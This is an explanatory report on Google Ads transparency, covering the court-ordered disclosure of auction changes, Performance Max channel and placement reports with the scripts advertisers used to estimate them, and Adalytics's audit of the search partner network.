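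Mehta declined to restore exact keyword matching mainly because Google had removed it more than ten years earlier. He had found that ending the opt-out from looser matching in 2014 brought more bidders into each auction and raised prices, and he agreed that restoring a true exact match would be a suitable remedy. But the plaintiffs called no advertiser to testify that it still needed the option, and Google's witness testified that automated bidding had largely made it unnecessary. Jerath, the government's marketing expert, answered that exact match "still has a role to play" because keywords determine which searches an ad can appear on, while automated bidding determines how much to bid, but Mehta called this argument "a thin reed".

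Jerath's distinction is correct, and it matters most when the conversion count is a poor guide to which orders the advertiser values. A bidding system learns to bid low on searches that bring no recorded orders, but it can't learn that a search brings orders the florist doesn't want, such as ones customers later return, unless the florist reports them. Still, the plaintiffs had to show that advertisers wanted the option in 2025, and an expert's opinion that it "would be useful" didn't show this.

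The plaintiffs' weakest request was for wider data access. It would have stopped Google from limiting advertisers' ability to export detailed, real-time data about all their campaigns, down to the most detailed level and including everything held in Google Analytics and several other Google products. Mehta wrote that the request "wildly misses the mark". The plaintiffs had never alleged that Google broke the law by restricting this data, and witnesses in the first trial had barely mentioned the products.

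Mehta did order Google to disclose material changes to its auctions. He had made detailed findings that Google raised prices in secret and that the secrecy helped it earn monopoly profits. He reasoned that advertisers build bidding strategies around the auction's rules and adjust when the rules change, so disclosure would let them make better spending decisions. It would also, he said, prevent Google from "continuing to make pricing changes in darkness". For the search-term data, he had required evidence that advertisers would move their spending to another search engine. He didn't require it for auction changes because the purpose of that order was to stop a practice from continuing.

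The plaintiffs had proposed a monthly report of every change. Google objected that this would be a heavy burden and might expose trade secrets, and its witness said it could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Mehta left the details to the plaintiffs and a new Technical Committee, but suggested they focus on full launches, or on changes that Google expects to raise prices for "the typical advertiser" by more than some percentage.

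If such a threshold were 5%, Google could make ten increases of 4%, for a total of 48%, and report none of them. The court had condemned a series of small steps, so the threshold would have to count increases cumulatively. The words "typical advertiser" leave another gap. Squashing costs the most for advertisers whose ads have unusually high click rates, so a change could raise their costs sharply while barely moving the average.

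The trade press saw the disclosure as a gain. Digiday, in *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised*, lists greater visibility into pricing among the ruling's effects and expects it to curb "sudden cost spikes". But the increases in this case were gradual, and the order doesn't limit what Google may charge. An advertiser that learns of a 5% increase can bid less or buy less, but has few other places to buy search ads.

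### The final judgment and the appeals

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, turned the ruling into binding terms. Google must periodically send the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee a report of auction changes that meet certain criteria. For each change, it must either supply its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. The plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate. Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must disclose any auction change that results from one, which sensibly addresses the worry about gaming.

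The judgment doesn't set the criteria or the frequency. The plaintiffs must propose them to the court within "a reasonable period" after the committee's appointment. Until the court approves a proposal, it won't be clear which changes Google has to report.

The committee has five members. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview Google's staff, inspect documents, and study the source code and algorithms, all at Google's expense. Advertisers can send it complaints. But its members report to the plaintiffs, must keep what they learn confidential, and may not comment publicly on their work. These experts may therefore see far more of the auction than any advertiser has, but advertisers will learn only what Google publishes, and the plaintiffs will check whether that is enough.

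Google can also contest the committee's recommendations. Mehta explained the judgment in a second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), where he wrote that he had settled remaining doubts in the plaintiffs' favor. He nevertheless gave Google a broad right to object in court because both sides had agreed to it. They assured him that they would bring him only the most important conflicts, but he wrote that the court was "skeptical."

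The judgment called for the committee to be appointed within 60 days, or by early February 2026. Auction disclosure is a small part of its job. Much of the rest concerns measures to promote competition in search, such as making Google share data with its rivals, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University. It is not clear whether the committee is in place, whether the plaintiffs have filed their proposal on auction changes, or whether Google has disclosed any change under the judgment. The two sides are still arguing about the details. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained to the district court that enforcers want measures that go beyond the remedies order.

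Both sides have also appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the monopoly finding overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins outright, its duty to disclose auction changes will probably end with the rest of the judgment. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

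### A bidding change announced in advance

In 2026 Google made a change that could cost some advertisers far more than 5%, and this time it told them beforehand. Since August 17, when a campaign is short of budget and beating its target, Google's bidding system steers it back toward the target. If a campaign has a target CPA of $10 and has been getting conversions for $5, its cost per conversion will gradually rise to $10.

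Such a campaign got cheap conversions because its budget was small. It couldn't pay for all the affordable auctions, so the system could bid low and collect the least expensive conversions. Suppose the florist has $1,000 to spend and an order is worth $12 before ad costs. If the ad cost per order rises from $5 to $10, the florist gets 100 orders instead of 200, and its profit falls from $1,400 to $200.

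Google collects $1,000 from the florist either way, but it may still gain. It can sell the clicks the florist no longer buys to other advertisers, and the florist's higher bids can raise prices for the ads ranked above the florist's.

The argument for the change is that the system should aim for the advertiser's stated target at every budget, which makes the cost per order easier to predict when the budget grows. Under the old behavior, orders cost $5 only while the budget was tight. If a florist was pleased with that cost and tripled its budget, the system would have moved on to more expensive orders and the cost per order would have climbed toward $10. The florist might well have concluded that something was broken.

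That benefits an advertiser that is about to spend more. An advertiser that isn't gets a more reliable prediction only because its results get worse. Many people would read a target of $10 as the most they are willing to pay, and there is no obvious reason for a system that is already beating it to stop. The change also leaves advertisers to prevent the increase themselves, since one that misses the announcement and does nothing pays more per order.

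Even so, the announcement helps a lot in practice, because the florist knows the date and direction of the change and can compare its cost per order before and after August 17. A rise from $5 to $10 would be clear within a week or two, even if the cost normally varies by 10% from week to week.

The court's disclosure order might not have required this notice. The order covers changes to the text ads auction, while this change alters the bids that Google's system submits for the advertiser, not the auction's rules. Most advertisers now use automated bidding, so Google can change what they pay by changing either the rules or the bids. The criteria that the plaintiffs propose will need to cover both kinds of change for advertisers to be told about them.

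The florist's simplest response is to lower its target to $5, which tells the system to keep paying what it paid before. But a $5 target is a tighter limit than the old combination of a $10 target and a small budget. If rivals bid more before Valentine's Day and orders start to cost $6, the system will leave money unspent, even though a $6 order is still very profitable. The florist would have to raise the target for the season and remember to lower it afterward.

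The advertiser could instead remove the target and ask for as many orders as the budget will buy. This comes closest to the old behavior while the budget is tight, but without a target, the cost per order can rise above $10 in a bad week. Or it could raise the budget until it no longer limits the campaign. It should first calculate the cost of the additional orders alone, because the average can again be $10 even when some orders cost more than the $12 they are worth.

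## Performance Max and the return of channel reports

An advertiser that buys only search ads at least knows roughly where its ads appear. Performance Max spreads one budget over all of Google's channels. Google withheld the breakdown by channel from advertisers between the product's beta test in 2020 and the middle of 2025. During that time, the florist could spend $1,000 and see $4,500 of credited sales without knowing whether people had seen its ads on a results page, before a YouTube video or in a Gmail inbox.

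### What the advertiser supplies and what it lost

The florist sets a budget, chooses which conversions it wants and can add a target CPA or ROAS. It uploads headlines, descriptions, images and videos, which Google calls assets. An online shop can also connect its product feed, a list of its products with prices and pictures. The florist can suggest likely audiences, such as past visitors to its site, and phrases that customers might search for. These suggestions don't restrict who sees the ads, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Performance Max*.

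Google's system decides which auctions to enter on which channel, what to bid, and which headline and picture to combine. Unless the florist opts out, it can also send people to a page of the site other than the one the florist chose. If the florist supplies no video, the system makes one.

Performance Max grew out of Smart Shopping, an automated campaign type for online shops. Google's own posts date Smart Shopping to 2018, though Search Engine Land's *Performance Max reporting for ecommerce* gives 2019. Beyer and Baharav (2018) introduced "goal-optimized" Shopping campaigns on May 3 in *Drive sales and reach more customers with new Shopping campaigns*, and Google's *Smart Shopping campaigns are publicly available today* (2018) followed in November. People date Performance Max to 2020, 2021 or 2022 because Google released it in stages. Google began a beta test in 2020 and opened the product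 to everyone on November 2, 2021. It moved Smart Shopping campaigns into Performance Max from 2022, as Indacochea (2021) had announced in *Performance Max campaigns launch to all advertisers*.

In a standard Shopping campaign, a shop could see its search terms and placements, block words and adjust its bids. Smart Shopping removed all of this, along with any breakdown by channel. According to *5 Ways To Extract Data From Google Smart Shopping Campaigns*, by the advertising agency Cypress North, the only controls left apart from the ads themselves were the budget and the target return on ad spend (ROAS).

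Performance Max started with similar gaps. Smarter Ecommerce, which sells campaign software to online shops, studied more than 4,000 campaigns for its *State of Performance Max 2025*. According to the study, shops in 2022 had no reports on individual products, assets, search terms or the rivals they met in auctions. Google did offer some information from the start, such as which audiences responded and which assets worked best together, but the florist couldn't see what each channel cost.

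Performance Max took a large share of shops' spending almost at once because Google moved existing campaigns into it, so that early share is weak evidence that shops preferred it.

### How one return hides another

The florist keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before ad costs, so it needs a ROAS of 2.5 to break even. Here is a campaign that looks healthy in total:

| | Spend | Credited sales | ROAS | Profit after ad costs |
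|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping ads | $700 | $4,200 | 6 | $980 |
| Display ads | $300 | $300 | 1 | −$180 |
| Whole campaign | $1,000 | $4,500 | 4.5 | $800 |

If the florist sees only the last row, it has no reason to complain. But without the Display ads it would earn $980 instead of $800, unless those ads contributed to some of the sales credited to Shopping.

The problem is usually smaller than this in real shops. In Smarter Ecommerce's study, ads built from the product feed accounted for a median of 90% of a campaign's cost, and typically between 74% and 97%. Most of these are Shopping ads, but the feed is also used for Display ads that show people products they have already looked at.

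Searches for the advertiser's own name can inflate the total much more. Suppose $200 of the budget goes to ads shown to people who search for the florist's name, and they buy $2,400 of flowers, for a ROAS of 12. The other $800 brings in $1,600, for a ROAS of 2, which is below break-even. The florist sees a combined ROAS of 4. If everyone who searched for its name would have bought anyway, the whole $1,000 produced only $1,600 of incremental sales, and the true return is 1.6.

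Estimates vary on how much Performance Max relies on searches for the advertiser's own brand. *Meet Performance Max, The Blackest Black Box Of All Google Ad Products*, a late-2022 article in the trade publication AdExchanger, reports that one retailer's campaign got 43% of its sales from brand searches, as calculated by Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce. *Audit Performance Max before you trust its ROAS* (2026), by a consultant at the software site PPC.io, covers 84 campaigns in 42 accounts. The median campaign got 14% of its clicks from search categories containing the advertiser's name, but in 12 campaigns the share was over half. These figures are rough because the consultant matched category labels to words in the account's name, and brand searches probably account for a larger share of sales than of clicks.

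The consultant recommends recalculating ROAS without the brand searches, so that a campaign with 800% overall and 180% on other searches counts as "a 180% campaign". This is the right number for judging the other searches, but it isn't the return on the whole campaign. For the florist, the method gives 2, while the campaign's true return is 1.6 if none of the brand sales were incremental and 4 if all the credited sales were. The florist would need a holdout experiment to find out where in that range its return falls.

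### Estimating the split with a script

Google's reports had different gaps, so advertisers could compare them. Mike Rhodes, who had run an advertising agency, wrote a script to do this, a small program that an advertiser pastes into its Google Ads account. In *PMAX SCRIPTS*, he dates the attempt to 2022. By his own count, more than 8,400 agencies and brands have used the script.

Search Engine Land's *How to track Performance Max campaigns with Google Apps Script* describes how to install the April 2023 version of the script. The user copies a template spreadsheet, puts its address into the code, authorizes the script and schedules it to run every day. The script fills the spreadsheet with the past 30 days of data and changes nothing in the account.

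The estimate itself is mostly subtraction. With made-up amounts, it goes like this:

1. Take the campaign's total cost, $1,000.
2. Take the cost that Google reports for individual products, $700, and count it as Shopping. This works because, according to Google's *Monitor and optimize your Shopping campaigns*, product-level figures cover only Shopping inventory.
3. Sort the cost of the other assets by type. Videos cost $60, so video gets $60. Assets labeled "marketing image" cost $90, so Display gets $90.
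4. Put the remaining $150 under "search/other".

The method works better for costs than for impressions. Google's *Manage a Performance Max campaign with listing groups* explains that when one ad shows several products, each product gets its own impression. Product impressions therefore don't add up to the campaign's total.

The weakest assumption is in the third step. Rhodes, in *FAQs & Support*, acknowledges that the script treats a marketing image as a Display ad because better information wasn't available. Google also uses these images in the Discover feed, on YouTube and beside search ads. If $30 of the $90 in the example went to Display, $40 to Discover and $20 to Search, the script would report three times the true Display spending, and the florist might blame Display for a Discover problem. The script couldn't separate Gmail or Maps at all.

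When Google released its own channel report in 2025, users noticed that its figures didn't always match the script's estimates. Rhodes explained that Google used data that scripts couldn't access. He gives no figure for the size of the error, which probably varies with how many images a campaign uses. An advertiser can measure the error in its own account by running the script on dates that Google's report also covers, from June 2025 onward. The comparison has to account for Google counting Shopping ads under Search.

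Rhodes rebuilt the script on Google's channel data in January 2026. For earlier years, an estimate is still all that advertisers have.

Other scripts relied on bolder assumptions. *PMAX Insight Engine* (2025), from the same site as the 84-campaign audit, also counts product costs as Shopping spending, but it estimates video spending from the number of views. It then splits the remainder between Search and Display. Search's share is ten times the campaign's conversion rate, with a minimum of 20% and a maximum of 70%. If $240 remains and the conversion rate is 3%, Search gets $72. If a good month for Shopping ads lifts the rate to 6%, Search gets $144, even though nothing about Search has changed. The spreadsheet labels these columns as estimates, but a client who sees only the chart could easily mistake this for a real change.

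A rough estimate can still reveal a large change, because an error that stays the same from week to week cancels out. The installation guide gives an example from May 2023, when its writer raised a campaign's ROAS target too far. Impressions shot up, results collapsed, and the daily split showed that the system had shifted to video ads. The team could see what had gone wrong without knowing the exact amount spent on video, and it put the target back.

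### Splitting campaigns, blocking the brand and leaving

Some advertisers split their products among several Performance Max campaigns so that each campaign's totals covered fewer products. An agency founder quoted by AdExchanger described a retailer that tried to infer which channels worked by comparing its own sales records with each campaign's timing, cost and matched search terms. The founder called this "a silly hack we shouldn't have to do". In Smarter Ecommerce's sample, the average number of campaigns per account nearly doubled between September 2022 and early 2025, though many advertisers split campaigns to set different goals, not to learn more.

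The drawback of splitting campaigns is that each one has fewer conversions to learn from. Smarter Ecommerce recommends at least 30 conversions a month per campaign, and preferably 60. It gives the example of an advertiser that had sorted its products by profit margin into many narrow campaigns. Some had only one or two conversions a month, and their results ranged from almost 100% below target to almost 400% above it.

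Some of that spread is due to chance rather than the bidding system. A campaign that averages two orders a month will get none about one month in seven, giving it a ROAS of zero for that month. The advertiser can't tell bad luck from bad bidding, so splitting too finely leaves it with less information despite the extra rows.

Google at first gave advertisers little protection against Performance Max buying ads on searches for their own brands, beyond a rule that it wouldn't match a search identical to a keyword in the advertiser's own search campaigns. The retailer with 43% brand sales had such a campaign, and Ryan said this overlap wasn't supposed to happen. It may have happened because the rule covers only identical wording, so a misspelled brand name could get past it.

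Google later added brand exclusions, which are meant to keep a campaign's ads off searches for a named brand. According to Search Engine Land's *Auditing the Performance Max black box*, an advertiser can exclude its brand from text ads while letting Shopping ads continue to appear. Ads still show on some excluded searches, and Ryan considers negative keywords more reliable. An advertiser that blocks its own name also needs a separate search campaign if it wants to keep rivals from taking customers who search for that name.

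Finally, shops could go back to standard Shopping campaigns. Performance Max's share of spending in Smarter Ecommerce's accounts peaked at just under 82% in May 2024, then fell by nearly six percentage points by early 2025, which still left it with about three quarters of the money. Advertisers didn't necessarily switch because of the missing reports. Kirk Williams, an agency owner quoted in the study, said he had moved clients because the results were worse, "simply following the numbers".

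Shops that ran both Performance Max and Shopping campaigns worried about bidding against themselves. Smarter Ecommerce warned that this could push up ad prices when both campaigns advertised the same product. Google's Ginny Marvin disagreed in a reply reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report* (2025). She said Google enters only the campaign with the higher bid into the auction. If so, the florist doesn't drive up its own ad prices, but a low bid in its Shopping campaign won't save it any money when Performance Max bids more for the same product.

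### From the beta to the April 2025 announcement

In late 2022, AdExchanger interviewed more than a dozen brands and agency buyers and found them frustrated with Performance Max but still spending on it. Their common explanation was "It works." They couldn't see their spending by channel or format, or which ads people had been shown. Two agency buyers suspected, without evidence, that Google was using Performance Max to fill unsold space on YouTube TV, its television service, and they had no report that could have ruled this out.

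Two European brands found out they were advertising in Gmail when their customers complained. The customers had mistaken the ads for emails sent without their consent, which raised the prospect of claims under European privacy law. Google offered no setting to turn Gmail off, but its representatives agreed to exclude it for these brands after hearing about the complaints.

At the time, Google defended the lack of a channel breakdown as part of the design. Its product manager Sagar Shah agreed that the system pursues conversions regardless of channel, and called this "a mindset shift that's really hard to do". Google had just started offering search terms insights for Performance Max, a report that groups search terms and leaves out costs, but it covered only the past 7 or 28 days. Ryan said Google could add a channel breakdown almost instantly, and AdExchanger predicted that it probably wouldn't.

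On April 30, 2025, Akabas (2025), in *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max*, announced three reports for Performance Max, which more than a million advertisers were using by then. The channel report would show the impressions, clicks, conversions and cost of each channel. The search terms report would be as detailed as the one for ordinary search campaigns, and the asset report would add impressions, clicks and cost for each headline, image and video. Advertisers had pieced together some information about where their ads ran, but Google had never shown them the cost by channel.

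The first version of the channel report was awkward to use. Smarter Ecommerce's *PMax Channel Reports are here!* criticizes it for covering one campaign at a time and not calculating ROAS, though advertisers could export the figures and calculate it themselves. The report also counted different things as "interactions". On Search an interaction is usually a click, while on YouTube it can be ten seconds of viewing, so a florist with 100 interactions on each channel may have had 100 visitors from Search and very few from YouTube.

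Google added each channel's share of the cost to the report in August 2025 and bulk downloads in September. *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns* (Chen and Erkaya, 2025) announced on November 6 that every Performance Max campaign now had the report. It also promised separate figures for search partners (other companies' sites that show Google's search ads) and access for agencies that manage many accounts. Google has since opened the breakdown for shops' campaigns to outside software, which allowed Rhodes to replace his estimates.

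### Why Google changed course

Google credits its customers for the change, though a company has an obvious reason to say that it listened. Akabas called the channel report "a top-requested feature", and Chen and Erkaya attributed the year's improvements to advertiser feedback. The complaints were real and persistent, but they had begun soon after the beta test, so they don't explain why Google acted in 2025 and not in 2022.

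Privacy doesn't explain the delay, because the amount a florist spent on YouTube reveals nothing about any viewer. AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max* makes the same point and quotes Akabas, who gave a different reason. Google hadn't wanted to release detailed figures without explanation because advertisers might misinterpret them or not know how to use them. Google could have addressed that concern by writing an explanation, which shouldn't have taken five years.

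The shift back to standard Shopping fits the timing better. It began about a year before the announcement, and Ryan thinks Google was fighting to keep a share it had gained partly by moving advertisers' campaigns for them. This evidence comes from one software company's accounts, and the money mostly stayed with Google, so the financial pressure may have been mild. Still, advertisers were choosing an older product with better reports over Performance Max, which Google had promoted as its main product for shops.

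There is less evidence that outside rivals forced the change. Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Amazon and Pinterest all sell similar automated campaigns, which Ryan describes as copies of Google's design. Advertisers would probably have mentioned a rival that was winning customers with better reports, but they mostly compared Performance Max with Google's own older campaigns.

The argument that antitrust pressure led Google to introduce the channel reports rests on timing. AdExchanger suggested in 2022 that Performance Max might attract antitrust action, and Google announced the reports while Judge Mehta was hearing evidence on remedies, including a request that Google share more search-term data. A company in that position might well want to look generous. But the lawsuit concerned search text ads, and nobody has produced a document connecting it to the channel reports. Google also kept extending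 the reports after September 2025, when Mehta refused the request for more search-term data and so removed the most immediate threat.

Complaints backed by a loss of business are therefore the best-supported explanation. The court case may have contributed, but so far there is little evidence that it did.

### Google's case for leaving the system alone

Google's *Evaluate Performance Max Results* makes the company's strongest argument, which is that a channel's average return can differ from its marginal return, the return on the next dollar. The florist's Shopping ads might have an average ROAS of 6 and its YouTube ads an average of 3. But if the Shopping ads already win the best searches, another $100 there might bring only $250 of sales, while another $100 on YouTube might bring $280. A florist that looked only at the averages would move money to Shopping and lose sales.

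This is correct, and it's a good reason not to rank channels by average ROAS. But it doesn't justify the Display ads in the earlier table. A system normally buys the best opportunities in a channel first, so the next dollar usually brings in less than the average one. If the average Display dollar brings in $1 of sales, the next will probably bring in less than that, and the florist needs $2.50 to make the ad worthwhile. The Display ads could still be worthwhile if they produced sales credited to other channels, or if the period was too short to judge.

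The channel report also doesn't give the florist the number Google recommends using, which is the return on the next dollar spent in each channel. It gives totals, from which the florist can calculate averages.

Google's performance figures are harder to assess. At the launch in 2021, Indacochea wrote that advertisers using Performance Max saw an average of 13% more "total incremental conversions" at a similar cost per action. The footnote cites only Google's data from July to September 2021, without the number of advertisers or the comparison that produced the 13%. Those months came before the general launch, so the figure must come from beta testers, who may have been unusually well suited to the product.

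In 2025, Akabas cited internal data showing that more than 90 improvements to Performance Max during 2024 had raised conversions and conversion value by over 10%. That may be accurate, but it compares Performance Max with an earlier version of itself, so it isn't evidence that the system does better when advertisers see less or interfere less.

Outside data gives the system some support. In Smarter Ecommerce's sample, Performance Max campaigns typically achieved between 95% and 116% of their ROAS target, even as the median target rose from about 4.7 to 6.0. Ryan complains that the system works "too well". The easiest way to reach a high target is to advertise bestsellers to people who already know the shop, and many of those people would have bought without the ad.

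Better-informed advertisers also seem to meddle less than feared. In August 2026, long after the channel report had reached every campaign, the PPC.io consultant found that 41 of the 84 campaigns had gone 28 days without an edit, and none had edits on more than seven of those days. The consultant had expected to find people resetting their campaigns every week. All the accounts had professional managers, so they aren't typical, but professionals are the most likely to read the reports and act on them.

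### Reports without controls

Google has given advertisers back more visibility than control. The table compares the two, using Google's help pages and Ryan's advice as reported by Search Engine Land in December 2025.

| What the advertiser can now see | What it can do about it |
|---|---|
| Cost and conversions for each channel | Nothing directly; it can't set a channel's budget or switch a channel off |
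| Search terms, with cost | Add negative keywords or brand exclusions |
| Cost and conversions for each asset | Replace the asset |
| Placements, with impressions only | Exclude particular sites, apps or videos |
| Cost of search partners as a group | Exclude particular partners, but not the whole group |

The first row matters most. A florist that discovers its $180 loss on Display can't tell Google to stop buying Display ads. Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* suggests indirect measures, such as supplying assets that suit the preferred channel, improving the audience hints and excluding unwanted placements. The florist can also raise its ROAS target, but that affects the good channels too, and the May 2023 case shows that a higher target can make the system buy more of what the advertiser wanted less of. To be sure of buying only search or Shopping ads,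 the florist has to move the money to an ordinary campaign. The channel report still helps with that decision by showing how much the florist could gain from the move.

Negative keywords apply only to Search and Shopping, so a florist that blocks "wedding" may still find its ads beside wedding videos on YouTube. Google's *About the search terms report in Performance Max* directs advertisers to a separate setting for Display and video.

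Several things also remain hidden. The search terms report is supposed to give the same detail as the one for an ordinary search campaign, so it presumably omits rare searches too. It combines text ads and Shopping ads, so if "red roses" performs badly, the florist can't tell which kind of ad is responsible. Google doesn't separate brand searches from the rest, so advertisers have to sort them with a script. The channel report's figures begin on June 6, 2025, so advertisers can't check how the system divided their money in the years when the complaints were loudest.

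In November 2026 advertisers noticed that Google plans to use the same channel definitions in standard Search and Shopping reports. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads Search and Shopping campaigns gain channel reporting in 2027*, found the plan in a help page note that gives no month for the change, and found no separate announcement. The seven channels are Google Search, the Display Network, YouTube, Discover, Maps, Gmail and search partners. It is unclear from the note whether advertisers will get a full channel report or just new labels in the existing reports.

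Google will count some ads under a different channel. Ads in YouTube's search results, for example, will move from search partners to YouTube. If the florist now spends $100 a month on search partners, including $30 on those ads, its reported partner spending will fall to $70 even if its ads don't change. Google hasn't said whether it will reclassify the older figures to match.

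## Placement reports and outside audits of where ads ran

A channel report can show the florist that it spent $300 on Display ads, but the florist needs a placement report to see whether those ads ran on a gardening blog or in a flashlight app.

### What the placement report lists

Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* describes a report in which each row names a web page, mobile app or YouTube video and gives the number of times the advertiser's ads appeared there. The report has no columns for clicks, cost or conversions.

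Some rows don't identify a site. "Google Owned & Operated" combines Gmail, Discover, some YouTube formats and other Google properties. "Anonymous.google" covers sites whose owners withhold their names from advertisers. If a YouTube video has since disappeared, the row shows only that it is no longer available, so the florist can't check what its ad ran beside. Google leaves out its search results because it doesn't count them as placements.

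An impression count is a poor guide to what a site cost. Suppose each click costs 50 cents and the florist's ads ran in three places:

| Placement | Impressions | Clicks | Cost | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site | 40,000 | 20 | $10 | 1 |
| Gardening blog | 10,000 | 50 | $25 | 3 |
| Flashlight app | 10,000 | 400 | $200 | 0 |

The florist sees only the impressions, so it would probably worry about the news site and overlook the app. The app cost 20 times as much and sold nothing, perhaps because people tapped the ad while trying to close it.

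Google tells advertisers not to judge performance by this report because it doesn't cover every channel. It tells them to treat the report as a "brand safety tool", meaning a way to find sites where they would be embarrassed to appear. Impression counts are enough for that purpose. But the incomplete coverage doesn't explain why the report omits what advertisers spent on the sites it does cover.

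In May 2026 Microsoft added clicks, spending and conversions for each site to the reports for its own Performance Max campaigns. Microsoft's *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026) says that most such reports show only impressions. Google could presumably supply the same figures.

Microsoft also advises advertisers to wait a few weeks before judging a site, because frequent exclusions can interfere with the system's learning. This advice benefits Microsoft, but it is also sound. As with a rare search term, a good site with few clicks can easily bring no orders by chance.

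### Scripts that flag or block sites

Advertisers with long placement lists use scripts to check them. Nils Rooijmans, who runs a search advertising agency, argues in Search Engine Land's *Mastering Performance Max using scripts* that Google's Display Network is full of spammy sites that produce fake clicks. Rooijmans suggests using a script to look up each site's spam score with an outside rating service and exclude the worst sites.

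In the support forum thread *PERFORMANCE MAX PLACEMENT SCRIPT*, Digital Experts (2025) asked for help pulling placement data for several markets. Google's staff pointed to sample code but said they don't write scripts for users. Rooijmans then offered a script that reports bad placements.

Because these scripts rely on the report, they can only block a site after an ad has run there, and they can't identify the sites inside the "anonymous.google" row. They also have to estimate a site's quality from its name or an outside score, because the report has no data on orders to check the estimate against.

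### How Adalytics investigated Google's search partners

Until March 2024, advertisers had no list of where their ads ran on the search partner network, the sites outside Google's own search engine that show its search ads. Google included the network by default in new search campaigns, and advertisers couldn't opt Performance Max campaigns out of it.

In November 2023 Adalytics, a company that analyzes ad data for advertisers, published *Does a lack of transparency create brand safety concerns for search advertisers?* A Fortune 500 client had been surprised to find its search ads on websites outside Google, including Breitbart.com, which the client said had been on its account's block list for years. Neither the client nor its agency could get a list of the sites from Google, so Adalytics tried to build one from public information.

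Many partner sites use a free search box that Google supplies. To install it, a site's owner adds a recognizable piece of Google's code to the page. Some organizations run software that visits millions of web pages and archives the code each page loads, so Adalytics could search these archives for Google's code:

1. It found 51,280 sites that had loaded the search box at some point.
2. Of these, 46,773 also loaded a second piece of code associated with ads.
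3. Of those, 36,612 had some evidence of showing search ads, then or earlier.
4. Researchers visited a subset in an ordinary browser, typed in searches and took screenshots of the ads that appeared.

The list included about 390 sites that seemed pornographic based on keywords, at least 197 Iranian sites, and more than 2,200 sites with long records of copyright complaints. Four sites belonged to entities under US sanctions. The screenshots showed FBI ads on the site of a sanctioned Iranian steel company and US Treasury ads on another Iranian site. About 21,000 of the sites Adalytics identified were parked domains, which have no real content and are often just a page of links and ads.

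Google disputed the report but, according to The Record, did not deny that the ads had appeared on the sanctioned sites. Campaign Canada's *Google Brokered Search Ads On Piracy, Porn And Sanctioned Foreign Sites* reports that the trade publication Campaign US independently confirmed the Breitbart ads.

### How much money was involved

Adalytics wrote that it could not say with confidence how much money, if any, had reached sanctioned entities. Advertisers pay for search ads only when someone clicks, so an ad shown only to a researcher may cost the advertiser nothing.

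Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, said the company had found no ad revenue shared with a sanctioned entity. That does not rule out advertisers having paid. Only 6,414 of the 36,612 sites appeared to have accounts for receiving a share of the revenue. On the others, Google could presumably charge for a click and keep all the money.

Adalytics also had access to clients' accounts, covering more than $1 billion of search spending. Search partners and an option that extends search campaigns to Display sites together accounted for 47.7% of impressions but only 6.7% of spending. An impression on Google's own search pages cost about 13 times as much on average. An advertiser who saw only an impression count might have thought that nearly half of its budget went to these other placements.

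The 6.7% covers the whole network, including YouTube and other respectable sites, so it isn't an estimate of spending on bad sites. Adalytics calculated that the same share of all Google's search revenue would be about $11 billion, but warned that its sample was very likely unrepresentative. The share for individual campaigns in the sample ranged from zero to more than 85%.

Google reported in *Understanding ads serving & reporting on the Search Partner Network* that sites with the free search box accounted for less than 1% of the network's impressions. Adalytics had named 30 sites as violating Google's policies, and Google agreed about some of them. By Google's count, the sites it acted against accounted for 0.002% of impressions between May and November 2023, and a much smaller share of spending.

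The two companies' figures give a rough idea of the money involved. At Adalytics's average, an advertiser spending $1 million on search would have spent $67,000 on partners and the Display option. If impressions cost the same on every kind of partner site, at most $670 of that went to sites with the free search box, and about $1.30 went to the sites Google acted against. The amount spent on objectionable sites was probably between $1.30 and $670, because Adalytics named only 30 of the thousands it had found.

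The financial loss was probably tiny for most advertisers. But a bank whose ad appears on a sanctioned company's site may have to explain the placement to regulators even if nobody clicked. Several advertisers told Adalytics that they objected to appearing on such sites whether or not they paid.

Google also complained that the screenshots appeared to be "modified and intentionally generated". The researchers did generate them intentionally, by typing in the searches themselves. Doing so is a reasonable way to show that Google's system would place an ad on a given site, but it can't show how often ordinary visitors saw one.

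Random sampling would answer that question, but it is impractical for outside auditors. If one impression in 50,000 (0.002%) is bad, an auditor would need to check about 150,000 randomly chosen impressions for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, and only Google has the full list to draw them from. Auditors therefore look where they expect trouble, and advertisers have to rely on Google's internal data for the overall rate.

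### What Google changed

About a week after the report, Google let advertisers temporarily remove campaigns of any type, including Performance Max, from the search partner network. AdExchanger's *Google’s Temporary Opt-Out; Finding Your Fans* (2023) describes angry complaints and a wave of advertisers leaving the network before Google made the change. Given the timing, the report very likely caused it.

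The opt-out for Performance Max ended on March 1, 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google unveils major Search Partner Network update as it removes opt-out option* reports that Google replaced it by adding partner sites to the Performance Max placement report and applying account-level block lists to them. The block-list change supports the Fortune 500 client's complaint, because it suggests that an ordinary block list hadn't covered search partners before. Google had been willing to exclude individual partner sites on request, but an advertiser without a list of the sites wouldn't have known which ones to ask about.

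Performance Max advertisers thus traded the ability to leave the network for a list of sites that they could block one at a time.

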